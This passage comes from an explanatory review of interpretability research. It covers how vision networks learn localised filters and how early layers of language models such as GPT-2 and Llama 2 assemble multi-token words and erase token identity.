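as small as possible. The first term penalises an inaccurate description, and the second penalises the use of many patterns at once. For example, the amounts (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same total when squared, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.42, so the penalty favours a description with one active pattern. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, credit Olshausen and Field with showing that this was enough to produce localised receptive fields like those in the primary visual cortex. The patterns were also oriented.

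A year later, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained oriented, localised filters from natural scenes with independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for filters whose outputs are as independent as possible, which is a stricter requirement than being uncorrelated. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

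A common way to do ICA is to whiten the patches and then rotate the filters until their outputs are as far from Gaussian as possible. One measure of this distance is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a signal divided by the square of its average second power, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian signal. A signal that is 0 nine times out of ten and otherwise 1 or −1 has an excess kurtosis of 0.1/0.01 − 3 = 7. An edge filter's output resembles this signal, so it also has high excess kurtosis.

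*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) found that the filters ICA learns from patches of photographs are similar to those in AlexNet's first layer. ICA uses no object labels and has no further layers, so the statistics of photographs are apparently enough to select such filters. But sparse coding and ICA explicitly optimize for sparse or independent outputs, while AlexNet was trained only to classify images correctly. The comparison therefore doesn't explain how ordinary training arrives at similar filters.

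### Localised filters from ordinary training

Ingrosso and Goldt studied this with artificial images whose statistics they could control. They generated smooth random images of 28 × 28 pixels and passed each pixel through a function that pushes values towards two extremes. A stronger push produced sharper edges. A network had to classify each image as coarse or fine, where the coarse images had twice the correlation length of the fine ones.

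The network had 100 hidden units, each connected to all 784 pixels. Unlike convolutional filters, these units had no built-in window, so any localised pattern had to come from training. After training, the network was right more than 98% of the time. About half of its units had large weights in only one small region, and together these regions covered the image. The other units had wave patterns across the whole image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the localised patterns closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same data.

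Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the images with Gaussian ones that had the same pairwise correlations between pixels but no sharp edges. The network was only slightly less accurate, but every unit now learned a spread-out wave. The architecture and task were unchanged, so the localised filters must have depended on statistics that the Gaussian images lacked.

The order of events during training fits this result. At first, a theory that treats the images as Gaussian correctly predicted the network's error. Its predictions began to fail when the weights began to concentrate in small regions. For a single unit, Ingrosso and Goldt split the weight update into a part that depends on pairs of pixels and a part that depends on groups of four pixels. The second part is zero for Gaussian images. When they left it out, the unit did not become localised, however sharp the edges in the images were.

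These images are far simpler than photographs. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks trained in the standard way on real image-classification tasks do not develop such localised filters. AlexNet's design already restricts each filter to a small window, so the experiment is mainly relevant to why many filters occupy only part of that window.

In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) later derived an approximate equation for the early training of one unit on data of this kind. In their equation, how fast each weight grows depends on the distribution of individual pixel values. If pixel values tend to be near two extremes (negative excess kurtosis), large weights grow disproportionately fast, and one small region of the unit's weights outgrows the rest. If pixel values are mostly close to zero, with rare large values (positive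 excess kurtosis), the weights settle into a wave.

Lufkin and colleagues checked this with 30 random starts for each distribution. The outcome depended almost entirely on the distribution, although the start affected where the region formed. Their equation predicted the exact position of the peak in 26 of 28 further runs.

Lufkin and colleagues also found that non-Gaussian data are not enough to make a network learn localised filters. For one family of distributions, which includes some with infinite kurtosis, they proved under mild conditions that a single unit learns a wave, and simulations agreed. On data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, ICA found localised filters, although their theory predicts that a network trained on such data learns waves. So ICA and network training can produce similar filters from photographs without working in the same way. Lufkin and colleagues had not yet tested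 their theory on photographs.

Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that their model also does not explain edges, because its units become localised but have no preferred angle or phase. They suggest that noise may be needed to explain orientation, since an earlier model of efficient coding had linked the two. So far, sparse coding and ICA account for oriented filters with an explicit objective, while the theory of ordinary training accounts for localised filters in simplified data. Nobody in this line of work has yet derived the full Gabor shape from training a classifier.

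There is some evidence that orientation tuning does not require convolution. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reported that the early layers of vision transformers became sensitive to oriented edges after training on simulated prenatal visual experience. The test used lines at ten angles and compared each layer's responses with a template for orientation tuning. It measured what a whole layer can distinguish, so it does not show the shapes of single filters.

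### Patterns that later layers share

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, looked for universal filters in VGG-type networks by comparing the weights themselves. From the second layer on, a filter has a separate small grid of weights for each output of the previous layer. They collected all the grids in a layer and computed their principal components.

In a VGG11 trained on ImageNet, the leading components were nearly the same in every layer from the second onwards. The same patterns appeared with grids 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also appeared, slightly distorted, in a network trained on random labels. The first layer had a different set. The study is evidence that spatial patterns can recur widely in vision networks, but its most general result is about the layers after the first.

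Guth and Ménard then built networks whose only spatial filters were the five leading patterns and their negatives, and trained only the weights that combine the channels (the outputs of different filters). These networks recovered most of the usual performance. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that filter each channel separately. Those networks performed almost as well when their learned filters were replaced with idealised ones, some of which approximated the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels.

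If a few standard patterns are enough, networks must differ mostly in how they combine them. Guth and Ménard compared these combinations on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the closest match they could expect. Networks trained on different photographs combined the patterns in similar ways over many layers, though less so towards the output. The similarity was only about 0.2 between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones. Two networks trained on different random labels were much more similar to each other.

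This limits what we can conclude from Chowers and Weiss's random-label result. Networks trained on true and random labels may respond to the same frequencies and use the same small patterns, but combine them in largely different ways.

Transfer experiments had already given researchers reason to think of the first layers as general. In these experiments, they copy layers from a network trained on one task into a network for another and train the rest. *How Transferable Are Features in Deep Neural Networks?*, published in 2014 by Jason Yosinski and colleagues, became a standard reference for the idea that early features are general and later ones more specific to a task. Chowers and Weiss cite it among the works showing that different networks learn similar features and that features from one task are often useful in another.

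The frozen-filter experiment is a reason to interpret first-layer transfer cautiously. If a deep VGG can learn CIFAR-10 almost equally well on top of random filters, it would probably also do well on top of filters copied from another task. Successful transfer shows that the copied filters keep enough information for the new task, but an experimenter would also have to compare them with random filters to show that they are especially suitable.

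### Networks with a narrow early layer

The number of filters in an early layer also affects what the filters look like. In 2019, Jack Lindsey and colleagues built a network called Retina-Net, in which two convolutional layers represent the retina and up to four more represent the visual cortex. They made the second layer a bottleneck by giving it very few filters. According to Harris and colleagues, this produced the round, centre-surround receptive fields that convolutional networks typically lack.

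A unit in the second layer combines the outputs of several first-layer filters. The experiment changed the first stage at which the network has to compress the image, not the first linear map applied to pixels. It still shows that training on photographs can produce arrangements other than the usual one.

Harris and colleagues repeated the experiment in colour, with between one and 32 filters in the bottleneck and ten networks for each design. They counted a unit as colour-opponent if some colours raised its response above its response to a black image and others lowered it below that level, and they defined opponency to stripes the same way. When the bottleneck had few filters, almost all units in the second layer were opponent to both stripes and colours, and most units in the next layer were not. The layers hardly differed when the bottleneck had many filters.

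The test is objective, but it doesn't separate round receptive fields from oriented ones, because both kinds show opponent responses to stripes. Harris and colleagues looked at four units from one bottleneck. Three resembled edge filters and one looked round, but they considered even these descriptions open to dispute because the pictures were noisy. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that a bottleneck reorganises the early layers than that it makes the units round.

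Harris and colleagues ran several control experiments on the role of the data. Units with standard random starting weights were never opponent. When the hues in the training images were all rotated by 90 degrees, the preference of one group of units shifted by the same amount, from orange-red to green. Training on house numbers, where colour matters little, produced many units that were opponent to stripes but fewer that were opponent to colours. When the researchers cut the images into squares and shuffled the squares, the share of units opponent to stripes in the bottleneck layer fell.

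The effect of the bottleneck was weaker on larger images. On ImageNet pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, the division of labour between layers appeared only in part, and only with the tightest bottlenecks. These networks classified 5 to 20% of the images correctly, so they may have been too small for the task. But networks reached up to 80% accuracy on an easier dataset of the same resolution, with six types of scene. Their layers after the bottleneck still did not show the CIFAR-10 pattern, except when the bottleneck had a single filter.

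## How do early language-model layers assemble words from tokens?

Researchers can draw the first filters of an image network as pictures, but the early blocks of a language model are much harder to inspect. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced the term "de-tokenization" in 2022, had made almost no progress with the early MLP neurons of ordinary transformers, many of which responded to several unrelated things. A neuron here is one of the numbers an MLP computes between its two linear maps, after the non-linear function.

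### Neurons for single words

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained transformers with a different non-linear function,

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

which multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share, so that strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, it turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal carried by one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a signal spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter. This encourages the network to give a feature its own neuron. In blind tests on models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a plausible explanation rose from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%.

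In models with 16 to 64 layers, many early neurons responded to words made of several tokens. One fired on "ing" when the token before it was "Trend". Three others fired on "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but not in English. Other neurons distinguished the "<" of Python code from the "<" of web pages or chat logs. So the term originally covered both joining fragments and working out which meaning a single token has in its context. Later papers have mostly used it for joining fragments.

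The researchers found neurons near the output that did the reverse. One in the last layer fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers".

Elhage and colleagues said that this survey was neither rigorous nor systematic, and that they were not very confident in most of their interpretations. They had not compared these neurons with those of ordinary models, and they suspected that the new function hid some features while making others easier to see. After publication, they became more pessimistic about their blind test because it used only the texts that activated a neuron most. A neuron can activate strongly for one thing and weakly for many others.

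### Phrases spread over several neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that detect specific properties of text. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from the activations of at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron carries the information. They tested over 100 properties, including whether the text contains particular compound words such as "social security".

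Researchers have found that a neuron in the early layers typically responds to many unrelated n-grams, so identifying a phrase takes a combination of neurons. In an invented example, one neuron might respond to "social security", "ice cream" and "prime number", and another to "social security", "hard drive" and "blood pressure". Only "social security" activates both, so the two neurons together identify the phrase even though neither can alone.

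The number of possible phrases is a reason to expect early layers to use superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but each MLP in the smallest GPT-2 has only 3,072 neurons. Superposition works as long as few features occur at once, which is the case here because a given token completes very few phrases. The weights of the Pythia models suggest that the MLPs in the first quarter of their layers use much more superposition than the rest.

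The neurons found in 2022 that respond cleanly to single words may therefore be partly due to a function designed to produce such neurons. Both studies found information about multi-token phrases in early MLPs, but a probe shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

### What the weights of GPT-2's first block show

An MLP can respond to "Trending" only if attention has already brought information about "Trend" to the position of "ing". Kamoda and colleagues studied this step in the first of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks, without running any text through the model. The first block is well suited to this kind of analysis because its input is just the sum of a token's embedding e and a position vector p, both fixed after training.

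If W combines a head's query and key weights, b is a bias and σ is the factor by which GPT-2 rescales its input, the attention score of the token at position i for the token at position j is

s(i, j) = [e(i)·W·e(j) + p(i)·W·p(j) + p(i)·W·e(j) + e(i)·W·p(j)] / σ(i)σ(j) + [b·e(j) + b·p(j)] / σ(j)

Apart from the rescaling, the term e(i)·W·e(j) depends only on the two tokens. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and computed this term for every token in the vocabulary. In head 7, the two tokens with the highest values were "sap" and "Al", which give "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top three were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". In head 4, "Liber" came first for "tarian".

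To go beyond chosen examples, they compared each head's values with how often pairs of tokens occur in a large collection of web text. A score of 1 means a head ranks the pairs found in real text above all others, and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 averaged 0.88, and two more heads scored close to 0.8. Four of the twelve heads scored below 0.5. One of these, head 1, mostly favours another copy of the current token, which doesn't help join "sap" to "iens".

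The two terms that contain only positions and biases add a preference for nearby tokens. The term b·p(j) grows steadily along the text and p(i)·W·p(j) oscillates, but their sum is largest for the nearest tokens. GPT-2 learns its position vectors, so this preference came from training. When Kamoda and colleagues ran real text through the model, head 7 attended to nearby tokens much as they had predicted from the weights.

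Some heads in the first block favour nearby tokens that often come before the current one, which is what joining fragments requires. The scores do not show what the model does with this information. Kamoda and colleagues also could not explain how the model avoids joining a whole-word token to its neighbour.

### When the whole word becomes readable

*From Tokens to Words* followed words through all the layers of Llama 2-7B. Kaplan and colleagues first took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling their tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They checked whether a simple classifier could separate words from nonwords using the vector at the last token. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% at layer 13. The real words it misclassified as nonwords were often rare or complex, such as "Unitarianism".

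The classifier might have detected common sequences of tokens instead of whole words. To check this, the researchers repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the tokens so far also often occur together but the word is incomplete. Accuracy there was only 61%.

They then tested whether the vector at the last token identifies the particular word. For words that are single tokens in the vocabulary, they split the word, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the vector at "ts" was closer to the embedding of "cats" than to that of any other token. They did the same with misspelled words such as "develpoment", which the tokenizer splits because of the typo. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding to compare with, so for these they inserted the vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and counted a success if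 the model wrote out the original word.

| Words given to Llama 2-7B | Test | Success at the best layer | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary words, split at random | Nearest embedding | Over 80% | 93.2% |
| Vocabulary words with a typo | Nearest embedding | About 40% | 66% |
| Words the tokenizer always splits | Repeat the word | 64% | 77.4% |

*From Tokens to Words* reports that a word usually takes three to five layers to become decodable, but the timing depends on the test. The repetition test worked best with vectors from layers 5 to 7, while the embedding test was most accurate around layer 15. A vector can contain enough information for the model to write the word without being close to the word's embedding, so the repetition test may succeed at earlier layers.

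The 22.6% of words that the model never repeated are also hard to interpret. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no internal entry for them, which would fit the classifier's mistakes on rare words. The model may instead have assembled some of these words in a form that the prompt could not bring out.

### Attention, then the MLP

The researchers measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In layers 1 and 2, counted from zero, the second fragment attended to the first much more than a single-token word attended to the token before it. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attended less. This suggests that the fragments were mostly joined by then, although attention weights alone cannot prove it.

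To test what the MLPs add to the residual stream, Kaplan and colleagues took words split into several tokens and zeroed the MLP outputs closest to the whole word's embedding, which came from about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could identify fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

The method partly causes this large drop, because the researchers removed outputs that pointed towards the word's embedding and then measured whether the stream pointed towards it. They avoided this problem in a test that split country names in two and asked the model for the capital. The model was right 88% of the time, compared with 95% for unsplit names. Removing random MLP outputs reduced accuracy on the split names to 74%, and removing those that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%. The model evidently needed the matching outputs to answer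 the question.

### Assembled words as new vocabulary

If a model can assemble a word into one vector, that vector might also work as an input token. *From Tokens to Words* tested this by adding new entries to Llama 2-7B's vocabulary. For each word, the method takes the vector from the earliest layer at which the model can repeat the word and converts it into an embedding with a rotation fitted on existing tokens. A short training run then refines the new entries without changing the original weights. The method leaves out words that the model cannot repeat at any layer.

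The larger vocabulary reduced the number of tokens in three collections of text by 10.5 to 14.5%. On English Wikipedia, the model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original model. Starting from the average of the fragments' embeddings instead gave 47.3%. The gap was much larger in Arabic, where accuracy was 53.2% with the assembled vectors, 21.1% with the averages and 53.5% for the original model. The assembled vector therefore contains useful information that an average of the fragments' embeddings lacks.

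*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) confirmed that these vectors are a better starting point than other popular choices, but found that the method saves only a limited number of tokens. Its own method also uses the partial words that a model assembles on the way to the full word. This saved more tokens with similar performance, especially in languages with little training data and non-Latin scripts.

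### Pairs of split words

The attention measurements and MLP removals don't show what each part contributes to a particular word. Busigin and Pinter addressed this in Llama 2-7B with pairs of words that share a fragment. In their numbering, Layer 1 is the second block.

This experiment also artificially splits words that are single tokens in the vocabulary, so each split word can be compared with its single-token version. The comparison uses canonicity, which is the cosine similarity between the vector at the split word's last fragment and the vector at the single token, both taken late in the model (Layer 30 of 32). For example, "po|or" has a canonicity of 0.91, so the model ends up with almost the same vector as for "poor". "err|or" reaches only 0.48.

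Canonicity also predicts whether the model continues a split word as it would the unsplit word. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. Where a word is split can change the prediction. After "ad|vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does for the whole word. After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", which would turn the stray "d" into "draft" or "diet".

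"Po|or" and "err|or" have the same last fragment, so before any attention the model has the same embedding at "or" in both (the positions match too). Whatever makes the results differ must come from the other fragment, through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time, and measured how close the late vector came to that of "poor". They report the result as the share of the gap closed:

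share closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Over 6,409 such pairs, the average similarity was 0.44 in the failed runs and 0.91 in the successful ones. Copying the attention output of Layer 1 raised the failed runs' average to 0.69, which closed 53% of the gap. No other single component had as large an effect. Copying an attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap.

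The patch also changed the model's predictions. Its most likely next token matched the one for the source word in 3.5% of cases before the patch and 27.6% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for successful splits. Patching one vector from one layer therefore produced about half the match rate of successful splits, so the remaining difference must come from something other than that vector.

To test whether early attention has this effect on any two neighbouring tokens, not just those that form a word, Busigin and Pinter made the same kind of patch between ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". They could not use a single-token reference for these pairs, so they compared the patched vector with the one from the source run. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs and 50.8% for split words.

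In the other set, the two words in each pair start with the same fragment and end with different ones. "Fo|lder" works well (0.94) and "fo|od" poorly (0.51). In these 6,254 pairs, the Layer 1 attention output at the last fragment was nearly the same in both runs, and copying it closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the Layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Attention brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the last fragment.

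### A weak signal from three heads

Each attention layer in Llama 2-7B has 32 heads, but only a few matter for this step. Copying the output of head 27 closed 17% of the gap. Heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and all three closed 39%, which is more than the sum of those two results. Almost all of the effect came from the values, which determine what information a head passes on, rather than from the queries and keys, which determine where it attends.

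The outputs of the three heads point only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with a cosine similarity of 0.053 on average, so the heads do not write the finished word into the stream. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√4,096 = 0.016, positive or negative. The similarity between the heads' outputs and the word's embedding predicts moderately well whether the assembly will succeed (a rank correlation of 0.52).

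### Longer words

When a word has more than two tokens, information from the first token has further to travel to reach the last. Busigin and Pinter used words such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion", which differ only in the first token, and copied the whole stream at the last token after each layer. The copy closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-token words, Layer 5 for three-token words and Layer 6 for six-token words, so most of the extra depth comes with the third token.

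The tokens in between pass information along. To show this, the researchers replaced the vectors at the middle tokens in a successful run with those from its failed partner. Since the middle tokens are the same in both words, any damage at the end of the word must come from information these vectors had picked up from the first token. In five-token words, each middle token mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each position further along.

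Replacing all the middle vectors at once did more damage than the total from replacing each one separately, 1.6 times as much in five-token words. If only one of these relays is missing, the others partly make up for it. This may explain why a sixth token needs hardly any more layers than a fifth.

### Twelve models and three ways of encoding position

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests in twelve models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In all of them, attention brought in information from the earlier fragment, and the MLPs then combined it with the last fragment. The number of layers this took varied with how the models represent position.

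Some models, such as GPT-2, use learned absolute positions. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so its effect on an attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi lowers the score in proportion to that distance.

| Position encoding | Models | Layer at which 80% of the gap is closed, two-token words | Four-token words |
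|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J 6B, Llama 2-7B, Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B | 1 to 3 | 5 or 6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-2 Large and XL, OPT 1.3B and 6.7B | 5 to 10 | 11 to 17 |

The paper summarises this as one to five layers for models with rotary position embeddings and five to ten for models with learned ones. BLOOM is in between for short words but as slow as the slowest model for four-token words. No other property that the researchers compared, including size, depth, tokenizer and training text, divided the models this way.

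The closest comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which have the same tokenizer, training data and type of MLP. GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reached 80% at Layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reached it at Layer 5. But GPT-J is also more than four times as large, and the study included no two models that differed only in position encoding.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that an attention head with rotary position embeddings can easily pick out the previous token, while a model with learned position embeddings must first compute which token that is. They have not tested this. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2 small already favours nearby tokens in its first block, so the explanation holds only if this preference is too imprecise to identify the previous token in one step.

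The comparison also makes it doubtful that the first block does most of the joining in GPT-2. Kamoda and colleagues studied only that block in GPT-2 small and thought they might have captured the main mechanism, because the model has only 12 blocks. But in GPT-2 Large and XL, copying the whole stream at the last fragment after the second block closed only 2.3% of the gap. GPT-2 small was not among the twelve models compared, so it may differ from the larger versions. Still, high attention scores between "sap" and "iens" in the first block do not mean that the model has assembled "sapiens" by the end of that block.

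### The problem with artificial splits

Busigin and Pinter use only English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. Canonicity compares a split word with its single-token version, so it can't be measured for the rare words, technical terms and names that models have to assemble in ordinary text. The method also counts a split as a failure if the model represents the word well but in a different direction from the single token.

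Most of the tests used isolated words, but the early layers seem to work similarly within sentences. The researchers looked for a direction in the stream after Layer 2 that separates successful splits from failed ones. A direction found with isolated words scored 0.94 on other isolated words and 0.91 on new words in Wikipedia sentences, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Artificially split words are also unusual inputs. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models can understand text with non-standard splits, although they very rarely produce such splits themselves. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, took this to the extreme by splitting questions into single characters. They counted a token as recovered if its embedding was among the five best matches for the vector at any character. The results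 for one set of school science questions, at the layer where each model recovered most, were:

| Model | Correct with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

All three models rebuilt many of the original tokens. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers reduced the number they recovered. But the share of tokens recovered does not predict how much accuracy a model loses. Qwen recovered the fewest tokens and lost the least accuracy, while Llama recovered more and lost far more. Either Qwen relies less on rebuilding the tokens, or it rebuilds them in a form that this measure misses.

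Yang and colleagues also removed the direction of each recovered token from the stream, from a chosen layer to the end. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started late. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable early on, yet removing them caused most of the drop in accuracy. Starting early also affects more layers, which may explain part of the difference.

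### Does the MLP look up a word or compute it?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP's part as retrieval. In their account, the model has an inner lexicon, and once attention has gathered the fragments, the MLPs fetch the word's representation from it. This builds on earlier work that treats MLPs as memories, in which each neuron has a key (the pattern it responds to) and a value (the vector it adds to the stream). In a simple MLP without biases, the output is

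MLP(x) = Σ f(k(n) · x) v(n)

where the sum runs over the neurons, k(n) and v(n) are the key and value of neuron n, and f is the non-linear function. If a single neuron responded to "sap" followed by "iens" and its value were the vector for "sapiens", the MLP would be a lookup table.

Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from α = 0, which zeroes the output, to α = 1, the unaltered model, and then declined. Because there was no threshold or sudden step, they argue that the MLP transforms its input continuously rather than retrieving a discrete stored entry.

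The smooth curve in this test is weak evidence against a lookup, because scaling a stored vector would also produce one. Suppose the stream is (1, 0) and the lookup adds the stored vector (0, 1), giving the correct result (1, 1). If α multiplies the stored vector, the similarity to the correct result is 0.71 at α = 0, 0.95 at 0.5, 1 at 1, 0.95 at 2 and 0.86 at 4. This pure lookup produces a curve with the same shape as the one from Llama 2-7B. The experiment shows that later layers respond gradually to the size of the MLP's output, but not how the MLP produced that output.

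The two accounts are also closer than the words "retrieve" and "transform" suggest. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that the model combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. In the formula above, this corresponds to many neurons each responding to some extent and contributing part of the word, as the overlapping neurons in the Pythia models would. The sum of these contributions can change smoothly with the input and still depend on what the model has memorised about particular words.

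An experimenter could test whether the MLP uses a lookup or a continuous transformation by changing its input instead of its output, for example by strengthening the signal from the three attention heads in small steps. A lookup with sharp boundaries between entries would switch from one word to another at some point, while a continuous transformation would produce intermediate vectors. Testing unfamiliar words would also help, because a model cannot retrieve a word it has never stored.

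## Is the identity of the original tokens erased?

Once the vector at "iens" represents "sapiens", the model may no longer need a record that the word arrived as "sap" and "iens". The assembled word could replace these fragments in the residual stream or sit alongside them. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* reports that, in the vector at the last token of names such as "Star Wars", information about "Star" becomes harder to read in the early layers, and so does information about "Wars" itself. Feucht and colleagues had expected to find the fragments still there.

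### Reading tokens with linear probes

A linear probe takes a hidden state h (the residual stream at one position after a given layer), computes a score for every token v in the vocabulary, and picks the highest:

score(v) = w(v) · h + b(v)

Feucht and colleagues trained such probes for every layer of Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. Each layer had separate probes for the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next one. They trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection.

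The main test used short factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". The researchers kept only the statements that each model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3. At the last token of the subject ("Mount Passel"), the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues place the effect at around layer 10. Accuracy fell much less at the subject's first and middle tokens. Both models showed the same pattern for named entities and multi-token words from Wikipedia.

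In Llama 2-7B, the probes recovered the token before a single-token subject almost 100% of the time. Their accuracy fell for subjects of two or three tokens, where the preceding token is part of the name. The model therefore loses the preceding token only when it belongs to the same name.

Feucht and colleagues think it unlikely that the Llama 2 probes failed because they were trained on too few names, since the first and middle tokens of the same names did not show the drop. They also counted how often the test sequences occurred in the probes' training text. The median count was zero for both names and other sequences, and removing the few common sequences did not change the result.

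### From the drop to a list of words

If tokens fade when the model joins them, the fading could reveal which sequences the model treats as units. Feucht and colleagues built a score for a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the token i places away. For each position in the sequence, the sum covers the two tokens before it, adding δ(t, i) if the earlier token is in the sequence and subtracting it otherwise.

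Suppose that at "Wars" the probability for "Wars" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the probability for "Star" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and nothing else changes. The score is (0.6 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.24. If the probability at "Wars" for the word before "Star" also fell by 0.6, the score would drop to 0.12.

An algorithm then cut 500 Wikipedia articles into high-scoring segments and listed the multi-token ones that occurred more than once. It found 1,808 sequences for Llama 2-7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities, and 892 for Llama 3-8B, of which only 5% were. The Llama 2 list contains "North Dakota" and "intermittently", but also "0 Women" and "enn State". The Llama 3 list has more phrases, such as "by per capita income". Feucht and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's vocabulary, which is four times larger and leaves fewer words to assemble.

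The method recovered only about 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles for Llama 2 and 0.1% for Llama 3. But Llama 2-7B passed the repetition test in *From Tokens to Words* for most split words, so a low score isn't evidence that the model failed to assemble a word.

A high score can also reflect more than erasure. Under the formula, fading inside a two-token sequence can contribute at most 2/5 = 0.4 to its score. "Fiction", which Llama 2 splits into two tokens, scored 0.60, so part of its score must come from earlier words becoming easier to read. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reference list of the units a model really uses, which makes any such method hard to check.

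### Neurons that write against their own token

The probes show that the tokens' identity fades, but not how. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) describes a possible mechanism in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's MLPs replace negative values with zero, so each neuron is either on or completely off.

Voita and colleagues looked for neurons that act as token detectors. They counted a neuron as a detector if five or fewer tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it was on at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens was present. The largest model had 5,351 detectors, all in the first half of the network. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". Each layer had detectors for no more than about 1,500 tokens, but the tokens differed so much between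 layers that the detectors covered over 10,000 in total.

Voita and colleagues compared the vector each detector adds to the residual stream with the directions the model uses to predict each token. One detector for "weather" made "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next token and "weather" less likely. Over 80% of the detectors added vectors pointing away from the tokens that triggered them. They believed this was the first known mechanism specialised in removing information from the residual stream.

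Subtracting a direction does not necessarily delete the information. If the stream contains 1.0 of the "weather" direction and the neuron subtracts 0.8, 0.2 remains. Because this neuron responds almost only to "weather", its push towards "patterns" and "conditions" also indicates that the token was there. The difference between "weather" and "Weather" is more likely to be lost, since both trigger the same neuron.

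It is also unclear whether such neurons cause the drop that Feucht and colleagues saw, and neither study tested this. The OPT detectors respond to a token regardless of what came before it, while the drop in Llama depends on whether the token completes a longer name or word.

### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe can fail even when a vector contains the answer. Suppose one number in the stream is 0 when the previous token was "Star" and either −1 or 1 when it was "Stone". The number determines the token, but no single threshold separates the two cases. Hiraoka and Inui (2025) ran into this problem in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*. A linear classifier could not extract a token's letters from its embedding, but a three-layer classifier got the first letter right more than 80% of the time in three of the four models they studied.

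The original tokens may also still be present in a format that the Llama probes can't read. Each probe learned from all kinds of positions, so it would miss a token that the model stores in one format in the middle of a sentence and in another at the end of a name. Probes trained only on last tokens could test this.

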